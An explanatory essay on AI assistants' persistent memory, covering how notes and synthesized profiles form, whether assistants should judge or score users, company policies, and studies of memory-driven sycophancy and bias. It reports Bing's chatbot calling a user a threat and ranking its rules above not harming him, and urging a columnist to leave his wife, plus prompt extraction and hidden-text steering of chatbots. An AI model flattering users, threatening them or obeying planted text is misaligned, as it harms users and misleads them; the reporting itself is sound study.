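# Should AI assistants with memory forget, and decline to score, their users?

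## How do AI assistants remember, and what would it mean to forget or not to score?

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that answers requests in ordinary language by running a large language model, a neural network that a company has trained on huge amounts of text. Early assistants of this kind started every conversation with no information about the user. Persistent memory is information about a user that an assistant stores and reuses in later conversations. ChatGPT has had it since April 2024, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 company post, and its main competitors have since added it. Much of this information is mundane and useful, such as a diet, a camera model or a home city. Some of it consists of conclusions about the user's character, mood or ability that the user never stated.

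Should an assistant keep lasting judgments of its users, or should its designers make it forget and decline to rank them? OpenAI argues for more memory because an assistant that remembers a person's projects and constraints gives better help. The Global Memory Workshop's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a meeting at Stanford, accepts that argument but argues that the user, rather than the company, should control the record. In *The Importance of Forgetting*, the philosopher Rima Basu (2022) argues that people owe it to one another to forget certain things, and that technology is making this harder. A middle position would let the assistant remember facts and preferences but never score anyone. Providers also keep some records for safety regardless of what users prefer, and there is a separate argument for that practice.

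### Why a language model needs notes

Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and an ordinary conversation doesn't change them. The model by itself therefore retains nothing from the conversation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, describes the company's interface as stateless by default, so the developer's software has to send the whole conversation so far with each new message. When a user asks a tenth question, the model processes the previous nine and their answers again. Developers can even write some of those earlier answers themselves, and the model will continue the conversation from them.

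*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, a law firm's guide to the subject (Loomba and Leong, 2026), compares this to rereading notes. The text the model receives for a given reply is its context. Context has a size limit, and models tend to miss things in the middle of a long one, so a company can't just paste in three years of chat and needs software to choose what to include.

### How a remark becomes a note

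*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey, describes a loop of writing, managing and reading memory. In a slightly simplified version of Du's notation, the model π answers a message *x* with the reply *a* = π(*x*, R(*M*, *x*)), where R(*M*, *x*) is whatever the reading step R fetches from the memory *M*. The updating step U then uses the message and the reply to revise the memory, giving *M*′ = U(*M*, *x*, *a*).

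When a parent who wants help with a bedtime routine types "I shouted at my son again," the system has to decide what to save, if anything. Du distinguishes three ways of controlling this. Developers can hard-code a rule, give the model a "save" tool that its output can trigger, or train the model to manage memory well by rewarding good results. *Agentic Memory* (2026) takes the training route and defines separate operations for adding, updating, deleting, summarizing and retrieving. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *PersistBench* that timing also varies, with some assistants extracting memories after each message and others at the end of a session.

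A saved memory is a note that the assistant writes during a conversation and that users can usually view and delete. In many products it is a short sentence, such as "User shouted at their son", perhaps with a date. The software may also convert the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, so that a later search can find the note even if it uses different words.

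Then comes summarizing, where (I)nference creeps in most easily.

In Du's harmless example, a user corrects a date format on three separate days, and the system merges the corrections into "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY." The same operation can merge three bad evenings into "user often shouts at their son." Du calls this consolidation step fragile and hard to validate. Repeated summarizing also discards rare details, which Du calls summarization drift. If the parent had added that the boy ran into the road, the system could easily drop that detail by the third pass and keep the shouting. ChatGPT's newer memory relies heavily on consolidation. OpenAI describes a background process that draws on many past conversations and keeps revising the result. This makes it a synthesized memory, which is a profile the system composes rather than a list of notes.

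Weeks later the parent asks for advice on a job interview. In the simplest design, which Pulipaka and colleagues took to be the usual one, the software puts every stored note before the new question. Other designs retrieve only the notes that look relevant, and OpenAI's current help pages describe ChatGPT as selecting context in this way. In both designs, the notes become text in the model's context and shape the reply just as if the user had typed them again. This works well when the note is "vegetarian" and the question is about recipes. But the software can also draw on each reply when it writes new notes, so, as Du warns, one bad entry can contaminate the memory for a long time.

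### Where the information lies

Visible memory is the part that a user can read and usually correct, such as a list of saved memories or a summary page. The assistant may also use a hidden profile that it does not display. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* acknowledges that the summary page can leave things out. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tried to measure the gap between visible and stored memory from outside. They invented users with distinctive personal details, had them chat with five commercial assistants, and then questioned the assistants to see which details they recalled. On average, the visible memory showed about 20% less than the assistants had stored. Companies don't publish the internals, so an audit like this has to infer what is stored from the assistants' answers.

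The provider record is what the company keeps about an account outside the assistant's memory, such as logs, safety flags and bans. It has its own retention schedule. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's view immediately, and the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations.

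The fourth place is the model's weights, or parameters. Chatting does not change them, but a company may later train a new model on old chats if the user's settings allow it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but does not remove it from models already trained. Loomba and Leong point out that saved information tends to be kept in something like an ordinary database, where an engineer can look up a person's entry. Nobody can find and delete a person's information in the weights that way.

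### From fact to score

"User shouted at their son" is essentially a stored fact because it restates what the parent typed. "User is stressed" is an inference, a conclusion the user did not state. "User has poor self-control" is a lasting judgment, meaning a stored evaluation of someone's character, ability, honesty or risk that affects how they are treated later. "High risk" is a score because it puts the judgment in a form that can be used to compare people. A score can be a number, a rank or a label.

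Every step in the chain rests on the same evidence, one sentence typed on one evening. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) offers a useful test for the early steps. It classes a claim about a user as grounded if it restates the evidence, and as reasonable if it goes one common-sense step further. Claims based on a group stereotype, or on nothing, are over-inference. "Stressed" is probably reasonable. "Poor self-control" turns an episode into a trait, and it's hard to see how one remark could justify that.

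Models readily infer more about people than the evidence supports. Sun and colleagues gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set tasks such as choosing a gift or describing the person's apartment. Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims went beyond the evidence. Some tasks, such as describing an apartment from three facts about someone's job and hobbies, practically require invention, so these figures aren't an error rate for real memories. But even in the gift task, 27% of claims went beyond the evidence. Real memories can also include psychological material. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a ChatGPT entry recording that a user "has a fear of failure."

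One research system goes all the way to numbers. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaVLM*, built an assistant that rates its user from 1 to 5 on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, proneness to anxiety and low mood). After each message, the system infers a fresh set of ratings from that message alone and blends it into the running profile:

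new profile = λ × old profile + (1 − λ) × latest reading

The weight λ starts low, so that the profile adapts quickly to a new user, and rises over time, so that the profile becomes more stable. Suppose the parent's neuroticism rating is 3, the remark about shouting is scored as a 5, and λ is 0.5. The rating rises to 4. If λ has reached 0.9 by the time things calm down, each later message scored as a 3 closes a tenth of the gap, and it takes seven of them to bring the rating below 3.5. (The λ values are illustrative.) The profile also keeps just its latest version, so the rating doesn't show that one evening changed it.

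Nie and colleagues want the ratings for a kind purpose, such as avoiding a gushing reply to an anxious introvert. But once users have numerical ratings, labeling some of them "high risk" only requires choosing a cut-off. The Stanford workshop's remedy applies much earlier. It would strictly separate what users declare from what models infer, and let users see and correct the inferences, so that systems don't treat passing behavior as a fixed identity.

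### Forgetting and scoring are separate choices

A forgetting policy determines how long an assistant keeps information. A policy against scoring bars the assistant from creating or using scores of its users, but still allows it to remember facts and preferences. A designer can adopt either policy without the other, so there are four possible combinations.

An assistant can both remember and score its users. The workshop report describes a hypothetical pupil, Alice, who moves between mathematics programs with a profile that rates her at 0.92 on linear equations and 0.48 on word problems. The new program can then start where she needs help, and few people would object to that. An assistant can also remember without scoring. It can store facts about the son, the difficult bedtimes and the parent's preference for short answers without ever rating the parent.

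A temporary chat roughly offers forgetting without scoring. It creates no memories and disappears from the user's history unless the user saves it, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety, according to its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

A company can delete a user's words but keep a score based on them, which is an odd combination. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as violating its usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. The score can therefore remain for five years after the text is deleted, when nobody can check it against the text. The score rates a chat, not a person, but it becomes a score of the user if the company uses it to decide how to treat the account.

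### Three kinds of forgetting

Basu separates three things people mean by forgetting. Archival forgetting lets information fade from use while a copy remains retrievable, like an old email on the 137th page of an inbox. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option works this way, since it reduces later references but leaves the source unchanged.

No-trace forgetting removes information so that no one can recover it. Basu thinks this is probably impossible among people, and it is hard in software too. To come close in ChatGPT, a user has to delete the saved memory and the original chat, then clear the same information from the memory summary, files and connected apps.

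Siloing keeps information within the context it came from. For example, a doctor who has examined a patient's rash should not bring it up loudly when the two meet in a shop. ChatGPT's project-only memory silos information by letting chats inside a project draw on one another but not on anything outside it. Basu ties siloing to contextual integrity, the view that privacy is respected when information flows according to the norms of the context in which it was shared. Nissenbaum (2004) introduced this view in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*.

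Archiving would keep the parent's remark about shouting on file but out of ordinary replies. Siloing would let the assistant use it for the next question about bedtime but not for the job interview. No-trace forgetting would have to remove the remark from all four places, along with everything the system had derived from it, because "poor self-control" can stay in a profile long after the remark is gone.

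## What judgments of users do current assistants keep?

Assistants mostly store ordinary facts and preferences. Judgments of character and ability seem less common, and the clearest examples come from a profile that software generated in the background. Users also find this kind of memory the hardest to inspect, and ChatGPT has moved steadily toward it since 2024.

### From notes to "dreaming"

ChatGPT's original memory was a list of saved memories. The assistant added to it only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July." OpenAI likens this to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot the rest. The saved memories also became outdated, so a user might still get dinner recommendations for Singapore long after flying home.

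In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", the background process behind ChatGPT's synthesized memory. It can add details to a user's profile that nobody asked ChatGPT to remember. For a year it ran alongside the saved notes because, according to OpenAI, it didn't work well enough alone. The June 2026 version is the new basis for all users' memory. Paying users in the US got it first. It needs about a fifth as much computing as before, which made it practical to offer to free users too.

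OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory by whether it carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current. Its own tests show gains on all three, including a rise in factual recall from 67.9% to 82.8% in a year, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. To stay current, the system rewrites "You're going to Singapore in July" as "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. This update depends on the trip's date, so the system would need some other reason to revise an undated judgment such as "User is impatient". OpenAI's published examples (cameras, hotels, takeout) don't include any traits.

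Users can read and correct a summary of what dreaming has produced. OpenAI says the summary may omit details that are less relevant, come from a source that the page doesn't display individually, or are "unsuitable for the summary." The company doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable. An unflattering conclusion about the user could easily qualify, though there is no public evidence that the summary omits any. The list of sources that sometimes appears under a reply can also be incomplete.

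Amanda Caswell, a reviewer who likes ChatGPT's new memory system and keeps it switched on, still worries about its wrong assumptions. In Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, she points out that users can find and delete a wrong fact in seconds, but a wrong assumption may shape every later answer without the user ever seeing it. That seems right, and it applies most to judgments. Someone whose profile wrongly includes "vegetarian" will notice when the recipes arrive, but someone wrongly described as "struggles with complex ideas" just gets simpler explanations and may think ChatGPT can't go into more depth.

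### Five other designs

Anthropic has gone in the opposite direction. Claude's older memory, which some business customers still have, was a synthesis of the user's chats that the system refreshed every 24 hours. In the current version, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude writes short individual topics during the conversation, and users can open, edit or delete each one. The new memory is easier to inspect, but when a user deletes a chat, any topics that came from it stay until the user deletes them separately. Under the old design, deleting a chat also removed it from the synthesis.

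Google's Gemini keeps notes that users write themselves or ask it to save (Google, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*). It can also draw on past chats. That feature reached free users outside Europe in February 2026 (9to5Google, 2026). It has since launched in the UK, where it is on by default, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. As of March 2026, paying users in the US could also connect Gmail, Photos, YouTube and their search history. Google offers these users "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world," though most of those other people presumably never agreed to it.

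Microsoft's Copilot collects details about users, such as their communication style, goals and recurring tasks. Users can delete these details one by one. Microsoft can use their chats to personalize what they see on its other services. At launch, Microsoft turned this memory feature on for everyone who had personalization switched on (Microsoft, 2025).

Vibe, which the French company Mistral AI called Le Chat until May 2026, is an assistant with an opt-in memory feature. Mistral AI's *Memories* promises that the feature stores only what users have explicitly put in their messages. Replika is an app for chatting with an artificial friend or partner. Its maker describes a memory with a visible part and a "deeper system" that draws on patterns across the whole conversation history.

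| Assistant | Default setting | Who writes the memory | What the user sees | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude | On for individuals, off for Team and Enterprise accounts | Claude, during chats; users can add to it | A list of all topics, which users can edit | Chats and cloud tasks in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work; each project has its own memory |
| Google's Gemini | Past-chat memory on at its UK launch; connected apps opt-in | Users, for saved notes; Gemini draws on past chats itself | Saved notes, and source labels on some replies | Past chats, plus other Google apps for those who connect them |
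| Microsoft's Copilot | On at launch for accounts with personalization on | Copilot | A list of saved memories, which users can delete | Copilot, plus Bing, Edge and MSN if sharing is on |
| Mistral AI's Vibe (formerly Le Chat) | Off until the user enables it | Vibe, during chats; users can add to it | A list of all memories, which users can edit | The older Chat tab, which Mistral is retiring |
| Replika | Automatic | Replika; users can add to it | Only part of the memory | The whole history with the companion |

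These are the companies' own descriptions. Jarin and colleagues' audit found that assistants stored more than they displayed, which is a reason for some caution about any promise of a full list.

Mistral has the strictest rule of the five. Mistral AI's *What is the Memories feature?* rules out saving anything the system has inferred, which would exclude nearly every lasting judgment. But Mistral admits there that it can't reliably tell sensitive details from harmless ones, so it asks users for consent to store health data. If its software sometimes misses a health detail, it probably sometimes misses an inference too. Mistral AI's *Make Memory work for you* (2025) also advertised a tool for finding "trends" in a user's memories, which is hard to do without inferring anything.

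The rule may not last, either. Mistral began merging its Chat tab into a single interface in September 2026, according to Mistral AI's *Vibe*. The replacement for Memories, Knowledge, stores a broader range of information.

Replika, at the other end, openly aims to develop a sense of the user's personality, and many of its customers presumably want that from a companion. But one user told Mistral in an interview that they needed "a hammer, not a friend" from an assistant.

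### What 2,050 real memories contain

The best evidence of what a memory system has actually stored, rather than what company pages say it should store, is a study by Dash and colleagues. They recruited regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that finds research participants. Eighty participants requested their data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and donated their chat histories. These contained 2,050 saved memories belonging to 65 of the participants. The study covers only saved memories, not the profile that dreaming generates in the background.

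Of the notes, 84 (4%) followed a request to remember something. ChatGPT created the rest without being asked. Dash and colleagues detected requests by searching for words such as "remember," "store" and "save." This method would miss requests phrased in other words, but it would have to miss a great many to overturn the finding that ChatGPT created most of the notes unasked.

An OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then classified 28% of the notes as containing personal data and 7% as containing the kinds of data that the GDPR specially protects, most often health data. Of the 65 people with memories, 35 had at least one note containing specially protected data. OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information proactively, so either the training doesn't always work or ChatGPT's standard for what is sensitive differs from the GDPR's. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain, because GPT-4o agreed with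 the researchers' own labels only 74% of the time on these legal categories.

Psychological information appeared in 52% of the notes, which is the finding most relevant to judgments. Agreement with the researchers was much better here, at 93%. The categories come from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. A note can belong to more than one category, so the shares in this table add up to more than 100%. The last column shows which examples count as lasting judgments.

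| Category | Share of psychological notes | Example, paraphrased | A judgment of the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desires | 73% | Strongly wants to make meaningful changes in his life | No, a wish |
| Intentions | 16% | Wants to focus on improving self-regulation | No, but it hints at a weakness |
| Emotions | 14% | Has felt lonely at times despite having friends and family | No, a report of a feeling |
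| Beliefs | 11% | Relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because doctors and money are in short supply | Borderline |
| Knowledge | 7% | Didn't know what a Gantt chart was, then learned | No, a fact about one occasion |
| Percepts (experiences) | 7% | Finds that marijuana helps them slow down | No, a report of an experience |
| Non-literal language | 2% | Describes their hair as looking like a basket of bananas | No |

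"Relies heavily" is borderline because it evaluates how someone behaves, and a system could treat a dependent user differently. None of the examples is a score. So the 52% figure mostly reflects people's own goals and wishes. It doesn't count judgments of users, because the categories describe what goes on in the user's mind and don't include evaluations of the user.

Still, a careless summary could turn some of these notes into judgments. "Wants to focus on improving self-regulation," for example, could easily become "has poor self-control," which records the user's goal as a defect.

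Dash and colleagues also found that ChatGPT kept far more desires and intentions than emotions and passing experiences. This fits OpenAI's policy of preferring durable details, and it is mildly reassuring for users who sometimes type in a bad mood. But 153 notes did record emotions, and a saved note stays on the list after the feeling has passed.

The study's main figure for the accuracy of the notes is that 84% were directly grounded in what users had said. This figure is the average share of a note's words that also appear in the user's history. It can overstate accuracy because common words match easily and because the history included earlier memories, so a note that repeated an old mistake would count as grounded. When Dash and colleagues compared each note only with the user's messages in the same conversation, the overlap fell to 63%.

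In a better check, GPT-4o compared each note with the history and rated how well the history supported it. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana," and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. GPT-4o rated that note as weakly supported, though most people would probably accept it. Some of the notes rated as unsupported may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see.

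Roughly 9% of the real notes lacked good support. That is far lower than the rate in Sun and colleagues' tests with invented people, probably because saved memories mostly record what someone typed. Still, 9% of 2,050 notes is about 185, or nearly three for each person who had any.

The study also suggests that ChatGPT left most of what people reveal in passing out of its saved memories. Dash and colleagues trained other models to imitate how ChatGPT writes these memories, and concluded that saving one from every message would have exposed even more sensitive information. Dreaming, however, draws on the chats themselves, so leaving a detail out of the saved memories may matter less now.

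### A profile in full

In May 2025, the programmer Simon Willison used a prompt that another user had shared to make ChatGPT print its whole synthesized profile of him (Willison, 2025, *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*). At the time, the software apparently inserted this profile into every new chat. Willison had earlier asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume, and it added a large sign for Half Moon Bay, the Californian town where he is based, because it had picked up the location from earlier chats. ChatGPT's memory also spoiled an experiment in which he wanted to see whether the model could work out where a photo had been taken.

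He posted the text, lightly redacted, under his username, simonw (2025). Much of it concerns databases, cooking and pelicans, but it also describes him as "highly analytical," with "strong technical expertise" and a good understanding of political systems. These lasting judgments of his abilities were in the model's context whenever he started a conversation. They are flattering and, as far as one can tell from his blog, true, but the same system could presumably write something much less kind about other users.

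If Willison's profile contains a score, it is most likely in the final section, "User Interaction Metadata," which lists details such as his device, the age of his account and the average length of his messages. One entry labels 30 of his last 121 messages "good interaction quality" and 9 "bad interaction quality."

The profile rated quality, but it is unclear whether it rated Willison or ChatGPT. A "bad" message might be one where Willison asked for something silly, or one where ChatGPT answered badly. If the labels rate the user, "7% bad" is a score, because OpenAI could use it to compare users. If they rate ChatGPT's answers, they are something any company would want to track, and the only odd thing is that the model can read them in a profile of the user.

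The numbers may also be unreliable. ChatGPT printed the text itself, and another entry lists Willison as active on two days out of the last one, which is impossible.

Willison was more reassured than his title suggests. He had worried that a silly conversation would distort everything afterward, but he admits that the system showed "quite good taste" in what it kept. He objected to losing control. He could browse and delete the old saved notes, but the only controls he found for the new profile were archiving a chat to exclude it and turning the whole feature off. He asked for memory that stays within a project, which OpenAI released three months later.

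One profile of one very heavy user is weak evidence, but it fits how synthesis works. A note about a single remark can stay close to the remark, while a summary of ten months of chats has to generalize, and general statements about a person are often judgments. If that's right, the move from saved notes to dreaming will have increased the number of judgments in ChatGPT's memory, even if each is more accurate than before. Researchers could test this with Dash and colleagues' method if they could get the synthesized profiles.

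### Judgments without a memory feature

Judgments of a user can carry over from one conversation to another even when memory is off. In February 2023 Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, got Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions and posted them on Twitter. A few days later he asked the chatbot for its honest opinion of him. It had no stored profile of him, but it searched the web and found his posts. It replied that he was a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality" and that its own rules were more important than not harming him.

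Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, had a similar but stranger and longer-lasting experience. The same month, he published a conversation in which the Bing chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. The story became famous, and Microsoft restricted the chatbot soon afterward. In an August 2024 column, Roose reported that other companies' chatbots now described him with suspicion. Meta's Llama 3 answered a question about him with a long rant that ended "I hate Kevin Roose." This was probably because the models had trained on coverage of the episode, much of it critical of him. He then added flattering text to his own website, in white letters invisible to human visitors, and some chatbots began describing him more favorably.

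In both cases the lasting record was public text, and the software produced a new judgment from it whenever someone asked. Neither man had a memory page where he could have deleted anything. Roose's trick with the white text also suggests that someone else could easily have pushed the judgment the other way.

We can learn little about ordinary users from these cases. Both men were unusually visible and known for embarrassing a chatbot, and the hostile replies came when someone asked about them by name. A parent who once typed that they had shouted at their son leaves no such record on the web. But as assistants search more and connect to more of a person's accounts, the difference between remembering someone and looking them up gets smaller.

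### What developers tell their models about judging people

Anthropic and OpenAI both have written rules on how their models should regard users. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, warns against assuming bad intent on thin evidence and against lecturing people who haven't asked for it. It also allows suspicion when a user gives cause for it. If a user asks how to whittle a knife in order to kill their sister, Claude should refuse, and it may stay wary for the rest of the interaction even if the user claims to have been joking. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, likewise tells models to assume good intentions by default.

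The limit "for the rest of the interaction" is sensible, and it was easy to keep when assistants remembered nothing between conversations. With persistent memory, someone has to decide whether the assistant should stay wary of a user after the conversation ends. The natural reading of Anthropic's example is that it should not.

The companies' memory rules are mostly based on topic. Claude leaves health, religion, politics and similar subjects out of its memory unless the user opts in. Even then, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, it never stores government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status. Excluding criminal history comes closest to banning judgments, since a criminal record is a common reason to treat someone as a risk. OpenAI's rule on sensitive information is also based on topic.

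A judgment can be about anything. "User gives up easily" doesn't obviously belong to any of the excluded subjects, and an assistant could infer it from chats about tax forms or chess. A list of banned topics will exclude "user has depression" but not "user is unreliable," which might do more harm if misused. Mistral's rule against saving inferences addresses the problem more directly, if Mistral can make it work.

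### Whether the profiles feed advertising

Copilot users without a Microsoft 365 subscription may see ads, and Microsoft says that personalized ads might use their chat history and saved memories. If users turn personalization off, the ads depend only on the latest content of the current conversation. A separate setting controls whether Copilot data is shared with Bing and MSN, so someone who turns off sharing may still get personalized ads. Microsoft doesn't show personalized ads in Copilot to anyone under 18.

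OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. It said it would choose ads based on the conversation's topic, the user's past chats and their earlier responses to ads, and that advertisers would not see users' chats or memories. Mistral AI rules out using memories for personalized ads or ad profiles.

Online advertising has used personal profiles for decades, but Dash and colleagues argue that the older platforms mainly need broad interests, enough to place someone in an audience, whereas an assistant needs information about a person's goals, beliefs and reasons. An ad system with access to that information could not only sell career guides to people who read about careers but also single out users whose saved memories mention a fear of failure. Microsoft says its ads follow users' interests, which wouldn't require such memories, but its privacy page doesn't exclude any saved memories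 from use in advertising.

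## What does memory improve, and what does it make worse?

Memory makes an assistant much better at tasks that depend on something the user has already explained. It can also change answers that have nothing to do with the user's past, and in controlled tests those changes mostly make the answers worse. Both effects arise because the saved notes are in the model's context, and models are not very good at ignoring irrelevant text.

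### What OpenAI's tests measure

In OpenAI's own example, an underwater photographer asks what to buy in order to use TTL, a system in which the camera controls the brightness of the flash. Without memory, ChatGPT produces a long checklist that covers several brands and two kinds of cable, and adds that the exact parts depend on the user's equipment. With memory, it has a record of the user's Sony camera, waterproof housing and two models of flash. It recommends one trigger by part number and warns that probably no single trigger will work with both flashes. The second answer is better, and the user didn't have to list any gear to get it.

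OpenAI builds its tests from cases like this one. Chaudhary's *How OpenAI's Dreaming V3 Rewires ChatGPT's Memory from the Ground Up* tabulates the results for successive versions of the system.

| Measure | A typical test case | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | A user asks for products that fit "my photography setup" | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Preference adherence | A vegetarian asks for meal ideas without mentioning their diet | 55.3% | 71.3% |
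| Accuracy over time | A user who has flown home from Singapore asks for takeout | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The saved memories of 2024 scored 41.5% on factual recall, so the success rate has doubled in two years. These are large gains on things users care about. Chaudhary reads the latest recall figure as meaning that roughly one fact in six is still wrong or missing. It would be useful to know which, because the user has to repeat a missing fact but may buy the wrong trigger because of an incorrect one.

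The measure of accuracy over time differs a little from the others because it partly tests whether an assistant avoids a mistake that memory causes. An assistant with no memory of the Singapore trip would be unlikely to have suggested takeout there to a user who was back home.

All three measures also test how often ChatGPT uses stored information when it is relevant to the question, so they reveal very little about how often it uses a memory when it shouldn't. An assistant that mentioned the underwater camera in every conversation could still get full marks for recalling it. The preference test does reward some restraint, since OpenAI counts instructions such as "don't bring up Stan again" as preferences, but only when the user has asked for it.

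Memory can improve an assistant's work without including any information about the user. According to the website Glasp, the legal AI company Harvey reported that its agents completed about six times as many tasks in tests once they could carry workarounds from one session to the next. The workarounds describe how to do a task, so a rule against judging users wouldn't affect them.

### When repetition is costly

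Repeating themselves to a chatbot is a nuisance for most people but a serious burden for some. The Global Memory Workshop report points out that patients have to keep restating their symptoms, medications, allergies and earlier diagnoses, and what has or hasn't worked, often while ill or under stress. Someone with a long illness who asks an assistant about a new symptom every few weeks has to supply the same history each time, and leaving out one drug could make the advice dangerous.

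The argument is even stronger for people with memory impairments, who may be unable to supply the history at all. An assistant that starts every conversation from nothing relies on the ability they have lost. A rule that made all assistants forget by default would therefore most burden some of the people who most need help, unless they could easily opt out.

This argument is based on how care works, not on a trial. The workshop report illustrates it with invented cases, such as Ethan, a boy whose family moves to another state. His new clinic imports his vaccination record, sees which shots are due and doesn't repeat any. Ethan's parent has authorized access only to vaccination data, so the clinic gets nothing else. The benefit depends on the right people getting one accurate list, which is much less information than an assistant would need for a rounded picture of Ethan.

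Many people also like being remembered. *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions* (2023) found that a chatbot seemed more intelligent and engaging when it quoted or paraphrased what users had told it before. The same references could raise privacy concerns. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, many participants said they grew more comfortable over time and so shared more. One contrasted this with ChatGPT, a "very intelligent box that I put information into." For a lonely person, the sense of a continuing relationship may be the main benefit of memory, and a test of factual recall would not measure it.

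But users' satisfaction is poor evidence that the answers have improved. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes a paper in *Science* in which people rated sycophantic answers, which tell people what they want to hear, as higher in quality and were more willing to use the same models again. If memory makes an assistant more sycophantic, users may well report that it has improved.

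### Memory and undue agreement

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American college students asked a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask an assistant, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then condensed each student's chats into a memory profile.

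Next they took ten posts from "Am I the Asshole," a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was at fault. In all ten, the voters had blamed the person who wrote the post. The researchers rewrote the stories so that any student might have told them, and ended each with a question such as "Was I wrong for not reacting more enthusiastically?" They put these questions to five models, with and without information about a student. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

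| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the student's full chats | Change with the student's memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

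Gemini excused the user about 30% of the time without a memory profile and about 75% of the time with one, even though the conflict was the same.

In three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the chats it summarized, even though a summary can't contain more information about a student than the full text. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize caused this, because it accompanied the profile but not the chats. If they're right, part of the problem comes from how developers tell a model to use its memory, which should be fairly easy to change.

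Two other findings suggest that the flattery didn't depend on anything in particular the models had learned about these students. The students rated how well Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini had inferred their personalities, and these ratings had no significant relationship with how often the models excused them. Long stretches of unrelated, machine-written conversation also made Gemini, Llama and GPT 4.1 Mini more sycophantic, by 9, 15 and 5 points.

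Jain and colleagues had Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini explain a possible government policy on each of ten topics, including immigration and taxes, and asked students how closely each explanation matched their own views. Access to a student's chats made no significant difference on its own. But when the model had inferred the student's politics very accurately, the match was a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than when it had inferred nothing.

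So a more accurate inference can make this problem worse. A common worry about memory is that it will be inaccurate, and the usual remedy is to let users correct it. Here a correction would presumably increase the slant. Some users might want that, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that users should be able to push ChatGPT a long way from its middle-of-the-road default if they ask, but the students hadn't asked. An assistant that infers a preference for conservative commentary and quietly applies it, rather than waiting for the user to state it, has made the choice for the user. CJR notes that no study has directly tested how personalization affects the news that chatbots present, which is where this would matter most.

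The experiment was limited to students, relied on GPT-4o for grading (it agreed with the majority of human graders 81.5% of the time), and used memory profiles the researchers built themselves because they couldn't access the commercial ones. Neither kind of personal context made GPT 5.1, the newest model in the study, significantly more sycophantic. This is only one model, but the result suggests that memory need not produce flattery. All five models are now old, so the figures show what can go wrong rather than how often it goes wrong today.

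### The same question from different people

An assistant can also understand a situation less well because of who is asking. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on a standard test of emotional understanding in which each question has a correct answer. In one question, Kevin, who has been in his job for a few years, unexpectedly learns that he is getting a promotion. The model has to choose what he is most likely to feel, and the correct answer is joy rather than pride, relief, hope or guilt.

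The researchers then added a profile of the user to the model's instructions. They wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each of 30 people. For example, a full professor at Stanford in one version might be an adjunct at a regional university in the other. The user's career has no bearing on Kevin's feelings. Nine reviewers checked the 42 questions for any whose answers might reasonably vary with a person's background, and the researchers dropped nine questions.

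| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.8% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

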